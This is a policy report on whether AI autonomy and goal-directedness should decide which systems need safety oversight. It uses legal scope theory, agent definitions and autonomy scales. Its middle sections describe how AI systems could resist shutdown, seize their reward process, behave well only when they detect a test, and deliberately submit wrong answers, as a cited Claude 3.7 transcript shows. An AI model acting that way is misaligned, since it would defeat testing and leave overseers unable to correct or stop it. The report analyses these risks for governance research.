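# Autonomy and goal-directedness as criteria for which AI systems need safety oversight

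## What a scope rule does and what an AI agent is

An AI system's autonomy is the degree to which it acts without a person deciding, approving or intervening. Its goal-directedness is the degree to which its behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. Some researchers and legislators want to use these properties to decide which AI systems need safety oversight, a loose term for duties such as testing, monitoring, incident reporting and human review. Most rules for advanced AI instead use the computing power used to train the system, the abilities it shows in tests, the field in which people use it, or the size of the company behind it.

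Every rule needs a line between what it covers and what it doesn't. Someone has to settle whether an electric scooter is a vehicle before anyone can argue about whether a speed limit is sensible. Lawyers call what a rule covers its material scope. The scope criterion is the test for what the rule covers, and where that test comes in degrees, the threshold is the value at which duties begin.

A scope criterion is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation given the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Moving a threshold usually reduces one error but increases the other. Over-inclusion burdens people who run harmless software, while under-inclusion affects those hurt by systems the rule misses.

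Both errors are hard to avoid because legislators can rarely write the risk itself into the rule. An inspector can't check whether a system "will cause a disaster", so legislators pick a proxy, something easy to check that stands in for the risk. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a mismatch between the proxy and the risk "governance misspecification". In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips kept getting faster, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still did little to keep computing power from adversaries. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space on a path that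 did not strictly count as an orbit. An AI rule has to withstand both technological change and deliberate evasion.

### What makes a legal definition usable

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because regulation must be proportionate, or under-inclusive, because a law must achieve its aim. It must also be precise and understandable, so that people of ordinary intelligence do not have to guess what a statute covers. EU law requires this under the principle of legal certainty, and US law under the vagueness doctrine. As a matter of good legislative practice, a definition should also be practicable, so that someone can apply it with little effort and the information usually at hand, and flexible enough to outlast technical change. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*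 records a further proposal, that developers should be able to tell before deployment, and ideally before development, whether a model will fall under the rule. That is difficult under any criterion that depends on how people later use the model.

Schuett then tested the term "AI" against the list, and it did badly. Many definitions of AI refer to the ability to achieve goals, which includes game-playing programs that don't need regulation. These definitions also exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it fails at its goal, even though regulators should worry about such a car. The word "goal" doesn't make the definitions more precise either. Schuett repeats an older complaint that they replace one hard-to-define term, "intelligence", with another. The same complaint applies to regulation based on goal-directedness.

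Schuett advises leaving "AI" out of the scope definition and defining the causes of the risk instead. These causes fall into three kinds: the technical approach (how developers made the system), the application (what people use it for) and the capability (what it can do). The verdicts below come from Schuett, who calls them necessarily subjective.

| Requirement | Definitions of "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
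|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Understandable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Practicable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Flexible | Meets | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

Because no column passes every row, Schuett recommends combining elements. For example, a rule could cover facial recognition systems that are used by police and built with supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Combining elements makes a rule narrower and more precise, but adding conditions can only shrink the set of systems it covers, so it cannot fix the row that every column fails. To fix that row, a drafter would have to join the elements with "or", which would make the rule over-inclusive again.

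One of Schuett's sample capabilities is automated decision-making, defined as "the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement". This is very nearly the same as autonomy, and Schuett proposed it as a scope criterion before language-model agents were a commercial product.

### The usual criteria

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. The developer knows this figure, and it serves as a proxy for capability, but it has become less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training run, and that "distillation", in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on abilities cheaply.

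A capability criterion uses tests of what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Capability is more closely related to risk than compute is, but it is harder to measure. A field-of-use criterion, which Schuett calls "application", looks at where a system is used, such as in hiring, policing or driving. It suits a system with one job better than a general-purpose model that may do all three. A developer-size criterion uses facts about a company, such as its revenue or research spending, and requires no inspection of any particular system.

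The criterion here is how far a system, once in use, acts without human involvement and how far it pursues an outcome.

### One model, three deployments

Suppose a small firm sells billing software, and some customers' invoices have started to contain errors. The firm can use the same language model to work on the problem in three ways.

An employee pastes code into a chat window and asks what is wrong with it. The model returns text. The employee reads it, perhaps copies some of it, and does everything else by hand.

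As a coding assistant, the model works inside a program that can open the firm's files. It proposes an edit or a command, which takes effect only after the employee presses a key to approve it. The model then proposes the next step.

When the AI system works as an overnight agent, the employee gives it a single instruction at six in the evening, to fix the invoices and have the corrected version ready by morning, and then goes home. The program around the system passes on the result of each action and prompts it for another, with no approval step.

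A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The model and its weights are the same in every case, but the scaffold changes. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies memory, tools and a loop in which to act. (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) splits this layer into a "harness" and a "scaffold", and uses "scaffold" only for the software that connects the model to tools and services.) The model and scaffold together make a system. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Deployment is putting a system to use in a particular place. The overnight agent might work on a spare copy of the billing software or on the live one with real customers' accounts, and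 those are two deployments of one system.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains why the scaffold deserves more attention. When a researcher asks a model what it would do in some situation, the researcher supplies a short description with the relevant facts already selected, and the model replies in text. An agent receives raw file listings, emails and documents and must infer what matters, and the scaffold converts its output into real actions. Good answers in a chat window are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation of embodied agents, such as robots, across 750 tasks, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of underlying model. Robots are quite different from billing software, but the result is evidence against inspecting only the model.

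Three more terms separate what people tend to run together when they call a system dangerous.

Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it to. The billing firm's model can write a command that erases a table of customer records, and this capability is the same in the chat window and at three in the morning.

Propensity is what a system tends to do when nothing forces the choice. Suppose an automatic test keeps failing, and the model is able either to repair the fault or to delete the test. How often it deletes the test is its propensity to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the distinction between capability and propensity a mathematical form. The standard model of capability puts the probability of success at $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$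 the sharpness of the transition and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, $\theta$ measures the strength of the tendency, and the paper multiplies two such curves, $\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$, then rescales the result so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. In the paper's example, a system that likes red must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight bias toward red can lead it to choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can like red a good deal and still choose correctly.

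They tested the idea on six families of language models, which they pushed towards one extreme or the other on colour preference, risk aversion, extraversion and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. This is evidence that propensities can be measured, but some of those tested, such as colour preference, need no regulation, and whether dangerous ones can be measured remains open. Drafters would also have to allow for propensities that cause problems at both extremes, whereas a capability threshold has an obvious direction. For example, a coding agent that never hesitates will wreck things, and one that always hesitates will finish nothing.

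Affordances are the tools, permissions and access that a system has in use. The model in the chat window can write the erasing command but has nowhere to run it, while the overnight agent may have the database password. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, treats capabilities and propensities as intrinsic to an AI system, and affordances, permissions and deployment context as extrinsic. It bases its advice on the extrinsic factors because too little is understood about how the intrinsic ones contribute to loss of control. It also separates affordances (the resources within reach) from permissions (the authority to use them), a finer distinction than most purposes require. Definitions vary across the literature and are worth checking in each paper. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), for example, "affordances"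 means a system's components and design, and executing code is a "capability".

The firm's three options are the same on the usual criteria: training compute, the developer's size, the field of use and the model's score on any test that its developer ran before release. None of these distinguishes the chat window from the agent with the password, but autonomy does. The example also shows why Schuett's label for automated decision-making is slightly inaccurate. The assistant and the overnight agent differ in an approval step that the employee switched off, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

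### What counts as an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards an objective with limited human involvement. The definitions in use roughly agree on this but differ in what else they require. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* does not count a system as an agent unless it runs in a loop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with the outside world and generality. It tested for complex goals by requiring that a system reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and work from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. The Index uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, without implying that the system has a will of its own, and this report uses the word in the same sense.

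On either definition, the coding assistant is as much an agent as the overnight system. It runs in a loop and changes files, and the Index includes several coding tools that require confirmation before sensitive steps. The term "agent" is therefore too coarse to distinguish the two, and a rule meant to treat them differently needs a measure of degree.

Autonomy and goal-directedness can also occur separately. A backup script that copies the firm's files every night runs for years without anyone's approval, but if the disk is full, it stops and doesn't try another way to copy them. A chess program that suggests moves to a human player chooses every suggestion to help win the game, but a person decides whether to play it. The overnight agent is both autonomous and goal-directed. It keeps working towards the corrected invoices when its first attempt fails, and nobody is there to see what it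 tries next.

By late 2026, AI agents are ordinary commercial products. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* names Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as software that gets more and more capability out of the underlying models, but notes that uneven reliability still makes firms less willing to deploy agents. The products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2025 already did research, filled in web forms, made bookings and ran office workflows. Some started work when an email arrived, with no person involved in the task. The companion volume to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists agents as a rapidly growing source of risk, and those risks as a leading obstacle to their adoption.

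Autonomy and goal-directedness are difficult for legislators to use because they can vary within a single product. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent ranges from passive question-answering to autonomous action on the web, all through one interface, so users may not know which requests will have real consequences. A developer can record compute once as a number, but an employee can change a system's autonomy by ticking a box, and no specification sheet lists goal-directedness. This raises the question of whether a legal duty can depend on these two properties.

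## The argument for regulating by autonomy and goals

The argument for tying legal duties to autonomy and goal-directedness begins with one kind of accident. It has five premises, which researchers have defended in separate papers.

1. The gravest harm in view is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.
2. Loss of control requires a system that pursues outcomes over time and can act without a person.
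3. Capability without those properties does not produce loss of control.
4. People can recognise the properties before harm occurs.
5. People can limit the properties without giving up most of AI's benefit.

A regulator who accepted all five premises could leave a powerful chat model largely alone and concentrate on the overnight agent. Premise 3 follows from premise 2, since a system that lacks something required for loss of control can't cause it, however capable it is. Premise 3 is listed separately because a compute threshold ignores it. The premises make autonomy and goal-directedness necessary for loss of control, but not sufficient. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, works alone towards a clean floor and threatens nobody. At best, then, the argument supports a rule that misses few dangerous systems but could still cover many harmless ones.

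Premise 1 rests on the severity of losing human control over AI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) lists an irreversible loss of control alongside large-scale social harms and malicious use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) ranks it first because it could end in human extinction. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the likelihood is very hard to establish and relies on the precautionary principle, under which people should assess a severe risk of unknown likelihood before they take it. It also cites surveys in which many machine-learning researchers saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from superintelligent AI. But surveys measure opinion, and precaution applies equally to an engineered pandemic that a person starts with a chatbot's help. Someone who ranks that danger higher can accept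 the other four premises and still prefer a capability criterion.

### Four characteristics of agentic systems

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They named four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how. "Fix the invoices" leaves nearly everything open.
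- Directness of impact is how far the system's actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far the system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and compiles the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and produces the review, so the person no longer chooses which papers to include.

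In this scheme, autonomy is closest to directness of impact, and Chan and colleagues distinguish it from agency. Many factory robots have autonomy without agency, because they run for long periods without an operator but stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Premise 2 therefore requires both properties.

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), the predecessor of the survey by Staufer and colleagues, adopted the four characteristics. Developers voluntarily disclosed a formal safety policy for only 19.4% of the systems it listed and reported an external safety evaluation for fewer than 10%.

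### Why a goal can make a system hard to stop

Suppose the billing firm's server will shut down at midnight, with the invoices half finished. Plans that keep the server running are more likely to deliver corrected invoices by morning, so a system that ranks plans by that result will rank avoiding shutdown highly, even if nobody mentioned shutdown and the system has no fear of it. Avoiding shutdown is an instrumental goal, a subgoal that helps with almost any final goal. Bengio and colleagues add others, such as gaining control over one's surroundings, learning more about them and improving oneself.

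Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of that paper, makes a more careful version of the argument for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, he explained that it assumes the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and acts rationally under uncertainty, gathering information whenever the benefit justifies the effort. It also assumes that the agent does not rule out in advance that interfering with the physical process that delivers its reward would bring high reward, and that trying this would not require giving up too much. Finally, it assumes that some course of action available to the agent would succeed in taking over human infrastructure.

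The plan with the highest expected reward is therefore to seize the reward process and then guard it. The probability that someone interrupts the process never falls to zero, so using more resources to defend it always raises the expected reward slightly. People either obstruct this plan or go without those resources.

Each assumption can be challenged, and Cohen makes no claim about which agents companies will build. Cohen has designed an agent to which the conclusion does not apply. It talks with a person in a sealed room, and pressing the button to open the door ends the episode whose reward it maximises. Nothing that happens outside can increase its reward, so it has no incentive to affect the outside world, however intelligent it is. The words "over time" in premise 2 are therefore important. The design does not suit most businesses, which want systems that deal with the outside world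 all day.

Bengio and colleagues state the general claim behind premises 2 and 3, which is that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of them would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but lacks the affordances to act on the world. On their definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one that artificially counts a category double does.

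This supports premises 2 and 3 but also exposes a weakness in how people use them. If intelligence is as necessary as goals for a system to be dangerous, a capability criterion would catch the same dangerous systems. Bengio and colleagues themselves expect the risk to grow with capability and compute. The two premises are therefore no reason to prefer autonomy and goals as the criterion for oversight. The reason has to come from premises 4 and 5, which concern what people can detect and what they can give up without losing much.

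### The agent that passes its test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), published in *Science*, proposes laws to address this worry. It focuses on long-term planning agents (LTPAs), which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period.

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, describes why it is hard to test whether such an agent is safe. A tester can find out whether the agent would escape human control only by giving it the chance, and if the chance is real, the agent may take it. A capable agent may notice that a chance is fake and behave well whatever its goal, because passing the test leads to deployment. Safe and dangerous agents would then both pass, so a pass would not be evidence of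 safety. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a trick could work for years, with hundreds of papers to support it, and still be irrelevant to agents that see through it.

Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reproduces a transcript in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 planned to submit wrong answers to avoid a consequence it had read about. The model then wrote that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and it submitted correct answers. One transcript can't show how common this is. The model recorded its suspicion where researchers could read it, but the paper warns that future systems may not do so.

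Cohen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not wait for a test. CHAI quotes them as writing that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", and that the resources needed to build them should be strictly controlled. They also propose mandatory reporting. In the interview, Cohen said a legislature could do this by writing the definition into law, listing the capabilities that indicate an ability to escape control, and estimating the compute and training methods such an agent would need. Systems below some level of compute and systems that only imitate humans would be exempt. The ban would loosen once researchers could show that an advanced planner was safe.

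So a rule that starts from goals uses compute and capability as proxies. It gives little weight to autonomy, since a system that writes ten-year plans for a human board to approve fits the definition just as well as one that carries out the plans itself. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) instead proposes replacing the compute criterion with the extent to which an agent operates on its own.

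Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some harmless or even "magnificent" agents, because nobody yet knows how to tell them from dangerous ones. The exemption for imitators is harder to defend. Cohen exempts them because a perfect copy of a human acts only as competently as the human would. Bengio and colleagues see imitation as a second way AI could become dangerous, since a system with ordinary human self-preservation could also run many copies of itself and share information among them very quickly. The exemption is also awkward to apply, because chatbots, as Cohen described them in 2024, were technically reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text.

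### Harm without agency

A person who wants to make a weapon can ask a chatbot with almost no autonomy for help and do the rest by hand. Defenders of premises 2 and 3 can answer that this isn't loss of control, because a person chose the harm and the authorities can act against that person. This answer works, but it limits the argument to loss of control. A rule based on autonomy and goals would do little about misuse, so a government worried about misuse would also need a rule based on capability.

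Systems used at scale are a more troublesome case. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. No individual decision looks important, and the total effect may be hard to undo by the time it is visible. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, their co-author David Krueger described a related worry, that competitive pressure can lead people to keep producing more with AI even when the result is in nobody's interest. Society can lose control of its direction in this way even if no machine resists shutdown.

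Some supposedly passive systems support the defenders' case. YouTube, Meta and Spotify have deployed recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning. When such a system maximises engagement over a long horizon, it has an incentive to change what users like, since users with more predictable tastes are easier to keep watching. It is goal-directed and plans ahead, even though it only suggests videos. The rent example is harder for the defenders to account for, because the harm could come from many landlords using one algorithm even if the algorithm planned nothing. Premise 2 holds for loss of control in the narrow sense, but not for serious AI harm in general.

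A small program may also be enough to turn a capable system without goals into one that has them. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks a question-answering system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, runs each suggested action through outside software, and feeds the result back to the system. Premise 3 still holds, because the answering system has become part of an agent. But a regulator who examined only the model would have approved it, so the duties would have to apply to whoever builds the loop.

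*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues against the separation. It uses "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, to describe what a system does without implying that it has feelings. To complete a long engineering project, a system must keep returning to the objective when something goes wrong, and that behaviour is what goal-directedness means. If so, premise 3 is true but describes few systems of interest, because the most capable ones will all have goals. The link is weaker for systems that only advise, since a program might be excellent at naming the best next step in a project without ever pushing to finish it.

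### Whether tools stay tools

Premise 5 has a long history under the name "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. A discussion forum republished that part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool then reports the result in a form people can use, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky expected very capable AI to work as a tool by default, because programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from what follows it. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal with a system asked to prevent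 human suffering. The system offers two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases, and a human reader can reject the first.

The writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools both economically and in intelligence. The economic argument is that the human reviewer becomes the bottleneck. If human review takes a fraction $h$ of the total time, then speeding up the machine alone can make the whole process at most $1/h$ times faster. Suppose the billing firm's coding assistant takes ten seconds to propose an edit and the employee takes a minute to approve it. An infinitely fast model would make the work only 1.17 times faster, while removing the approval step would make it seven times faster.

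The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Chan and colleagues expect the same economic pressure. They add that a system free to choose its own method can find solutions people would not, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did with its baffling move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

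Gwern's intelligence argument is that an agent can do anything a tool can, by limiting itself to communication, and can also choose which data to learn from and how long to compute. However, many of these choices happen inside the program. One of Gwern's examples is attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. A chat model uses attention without acting outside the chat. Requiring approval for outside actions would not restrict such internal choices, so the intelligence argument is a weaker objection to premise 5 than the economic one.

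The economic argument has mostly proved correct. In October 2024, *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) described developers' excitement at the possibility of sophisticated general-purpose agents. Little more than a year later, the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued were in wide use. Karnofsky was right that broad ability could arrive in tool form, since the first popular chatbots only produced text. But developers then gave them tools and ran them in a loop, so they could do more than produce text. The shift to agents was still incomplete in 2026, with unreliability holding some firms back.

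None of this refutes premise 5, which is about what people can do if they choose to. Karnofsky had already considered that people might build agents in a race for power, and said the remedy was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. Gwern's argument shows why voluntary restraint would not last, which is a reason to have a rule. It also means the rule would sacrifice more, because in jobs like the overnight repair much of the benefit comes from removing the person.

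### A capable system without goals

The most developed attempt to reduce that price is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing any outcome. One part, the world model, generates theories $T$ to explain the available data $D$. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how briefly one can state it. The other part, the inference machine, estimates the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ by averaging over the theories:

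$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Each question has exactly one correct number, so a perfectly trained system could not pick an answer for its effect on the world. A published forecast can still change the outcome it predicts, as with an election. The proposal deals with this by having the system answer questions about a hypothetical world where it has no influence on events.

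Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to be used by scientists for research and as a guardrail on ordinary agents. Before the billing agent erased a table, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the command if the estimate exceeded a limit. Averaging over different readings of an instruction helps because instructions are ambiguous. If one plausible reading of "fix the invoices" includes keeping the old records, the harm under that reading counts towards the estimate even if another reading permits the deletion.

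This is a research plan, and large parts of it remain unproven. Exact calculation is infeasible, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and in early 2025 the methods for doing so had handled only short theories in specific domains. A guardrail would also have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Even if everything worked, the system would supply predictions and explanations, and someone else would still have to do the work. Premise 5 is therefore more convincing for scientific research than for office labour, where the benefit would depend on agents checked by the guardrail.

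### Recognising the properties in advance

Premise 4 remains open because it depends on measurement. Cohen's definition is based on what a developer designed a system to do. The developer knows this before deployment, and the system can't hide it by behaving well in tests. Chan and colleagues give reasons to doubt that knowing the design is enough. Language models trained to predict text turned out to reason in steps when prompted, which helps with long tasks, though nobody had explicitly built in that ability. Even a simple prediction program, depending on how people train it, can shift users' interests instead of predicting them better. A regulator reading the design documents would miss both. Watching the system act might reveal them, provided it acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

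## What autonomy means

Autonomy can mean acting without human intervention, coping without human help, or choosing one's own goals. Anyone who wants to measure it has to decide first which of these they mean. Policy texts often conflate the three, although a system can have any one without the other two.

### Three senses of the word

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. The first, self-directedness, is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. The second, self-sufficiency, is the ability to look after oneself, as in the French word *autonome* when it describes a person who can live independently.

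The early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could do a good deal alone, but a large team of engineers micromanaged them because failure would have been very expensive and NASA did not fully trust them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake is over-trust, where people leave a machine alone in a situation it can't handle. The billing firm would make that mistake if it let a weak model work on live accounts overnight, because the model would do the job badly and nobody would intervene.

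Over-trust is the more worrying mistake for a regulator. A rule that equated autonomy with competence would miss it, because a weak model that was trusted too much would score low and fall outside the rule. Schuett found the same gap in definitions of AI, which exclude a self-driving car that can't recognise pedestrians.

Choosing one's own ends doesn't fit well under either self-sufficiency or self-directedness. The computer scientist Michael Luck and colleagues argued that generating one's own goals should define autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues treat this as a version of self-sufficiency, while *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) puts it under self-directedness. But the overnight agent has plenty of self-directedness even though it chooses only how to repair the invoices, not whether to repair them. A research program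 that proposed its own project every morning, then waited for permission before each step, would choose its ends and have almost no self-directedness.

Carro and Lagnado's experiments suggest that ordinary people care more about who chose the means than who chose the goal. Participants read a short story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far the system and its user had each caused the losses. When the user ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI decided to hack, the AI scored 80 and the user 51. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal of getting money, to increase its influence. The AI scored 78 and the user 48, not significantly different from the second version. These are lay reactions to fiction and don't show what the law should be. Still, a rule that covered only AI systems that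 choose their own goals would leave out cases in which people already see the AI as more of a cause than its user.

Current definitions often share this confusion. Jego (2026) surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks in *Mind the Gap*, and criticises legal definitions for treating autonomy as a single quantity and confusing what a model can do with how an agent is built. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, separates five dimensions of "agenticness": interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. It defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, which is closer to being able to manage without help than to being left unsupervised. It also quotes OpenAI, whose agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, whose agents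 direct their own processes, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". An agent that directs its own work but fails at the task meets Anthropic's wording but arguably not OpenAI's.

The sense of autonomy that matters most for an oversight rule is acting without intervention, because oversight is a kind of intervention. Coping without help matters mainly for predicting whether people will keep supervising a system, since they stop supervising systems that seem to manage. Choosing ends is a question about goals, which a drafter does better to ask separately.

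### Three ways to grade it

Most scales of autonomy derive from one that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in the 1970s for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 of their ten levels, the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. From level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting for approval. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports if asked, at level 9 it decides whether to report, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

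Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate, and how far. In the billing firm's chat window, analysis is highly automated, but gathering and acting are not, because the employee pastes in the code and carries out any repair by hand. The coding assistant opens the files itself, so gathering is more automated, but it still needs a keypress to act. The overnight agent has a high level of automation in all four functions.

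In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. They define autonomy as how far an agent's makers intended it to work without its user taking part. To show that autonomy differs from capability, they imagine an agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same at every level. At each level, the user asks it for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

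| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views. The user can pause it or request changes but can't take over. |
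| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential choice confirmed. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the logs or hit an emergency off-switch. |

Companies have started to use these levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort a firm's own agents by risk, with stricter controls at the higher levels. A statute would need to change who counts as the "user". Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so an agent could be at level 2, in constant consultation, with no human involved.

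Their proposed test also brings back the ambiguity that their definition removes. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a pass mark, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then closer help, until it passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed to pass. But an agent can fail the solo round either because it isn't good enough or because its designers told it to wait for permission, which nobody is there to give. A regulator would want to treat these two agents very differently, but couldn't tell them apart from the result alone.

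The coarsest scale is in the OECD (2021) framework for classifying AI systems, which has four degrees of "action autonomy". A system with no autonomy supports a human and cannot act on its own output. With low autonomy it acts if a human agrees (human in the loop), with medium autonomy it acts unless a human vetoes (human on the loop), and with high autonomy it acts without human involvement (human out of the loop). In a worked example, the OECD (2022) rates a credit-scoring system as medium. It cautions that nearly all the answers for a general-purpose system depend on the particular use. The four degrees are easy to write into law, but they cover only acting, the last of Parasuraman and colleagues' functions.

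### The case against levels

The strongest criticism of such scales came from *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board report to the US Secretary of Defense. The board's task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Defense Department had funded, and recommended abandoning the idea, though it also found that the armed forces were making too little use of autonomous technology.

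The main reason was that a system has no single level of autonomy. Several functions run at once, and people may delegate some while keeping control of others. A drone can fly itself between waypoints while a person decides where to point the camera. The division also changes during a mission, so a drone that takes off on its own may need a crew if the weather worsens. According to the board, Sheridan had meant the levels as a vocabulary for describing a system's state at a given moment, and the services had misread them as a series of machines to build. This reading drew attention to the computer and away from the people around it. The board noted that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol of "unmanned" aircraft.

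Bradshaw and colleagues agreed with the criticism and added that levels cannot always be ranked. For example, it isn't clear whether a machine with low self-sufficiency and high self-directedness belongs above or below one with the reverse. The ten-level scale has the same fault, because levels 1 to 6 concern who decides, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards.

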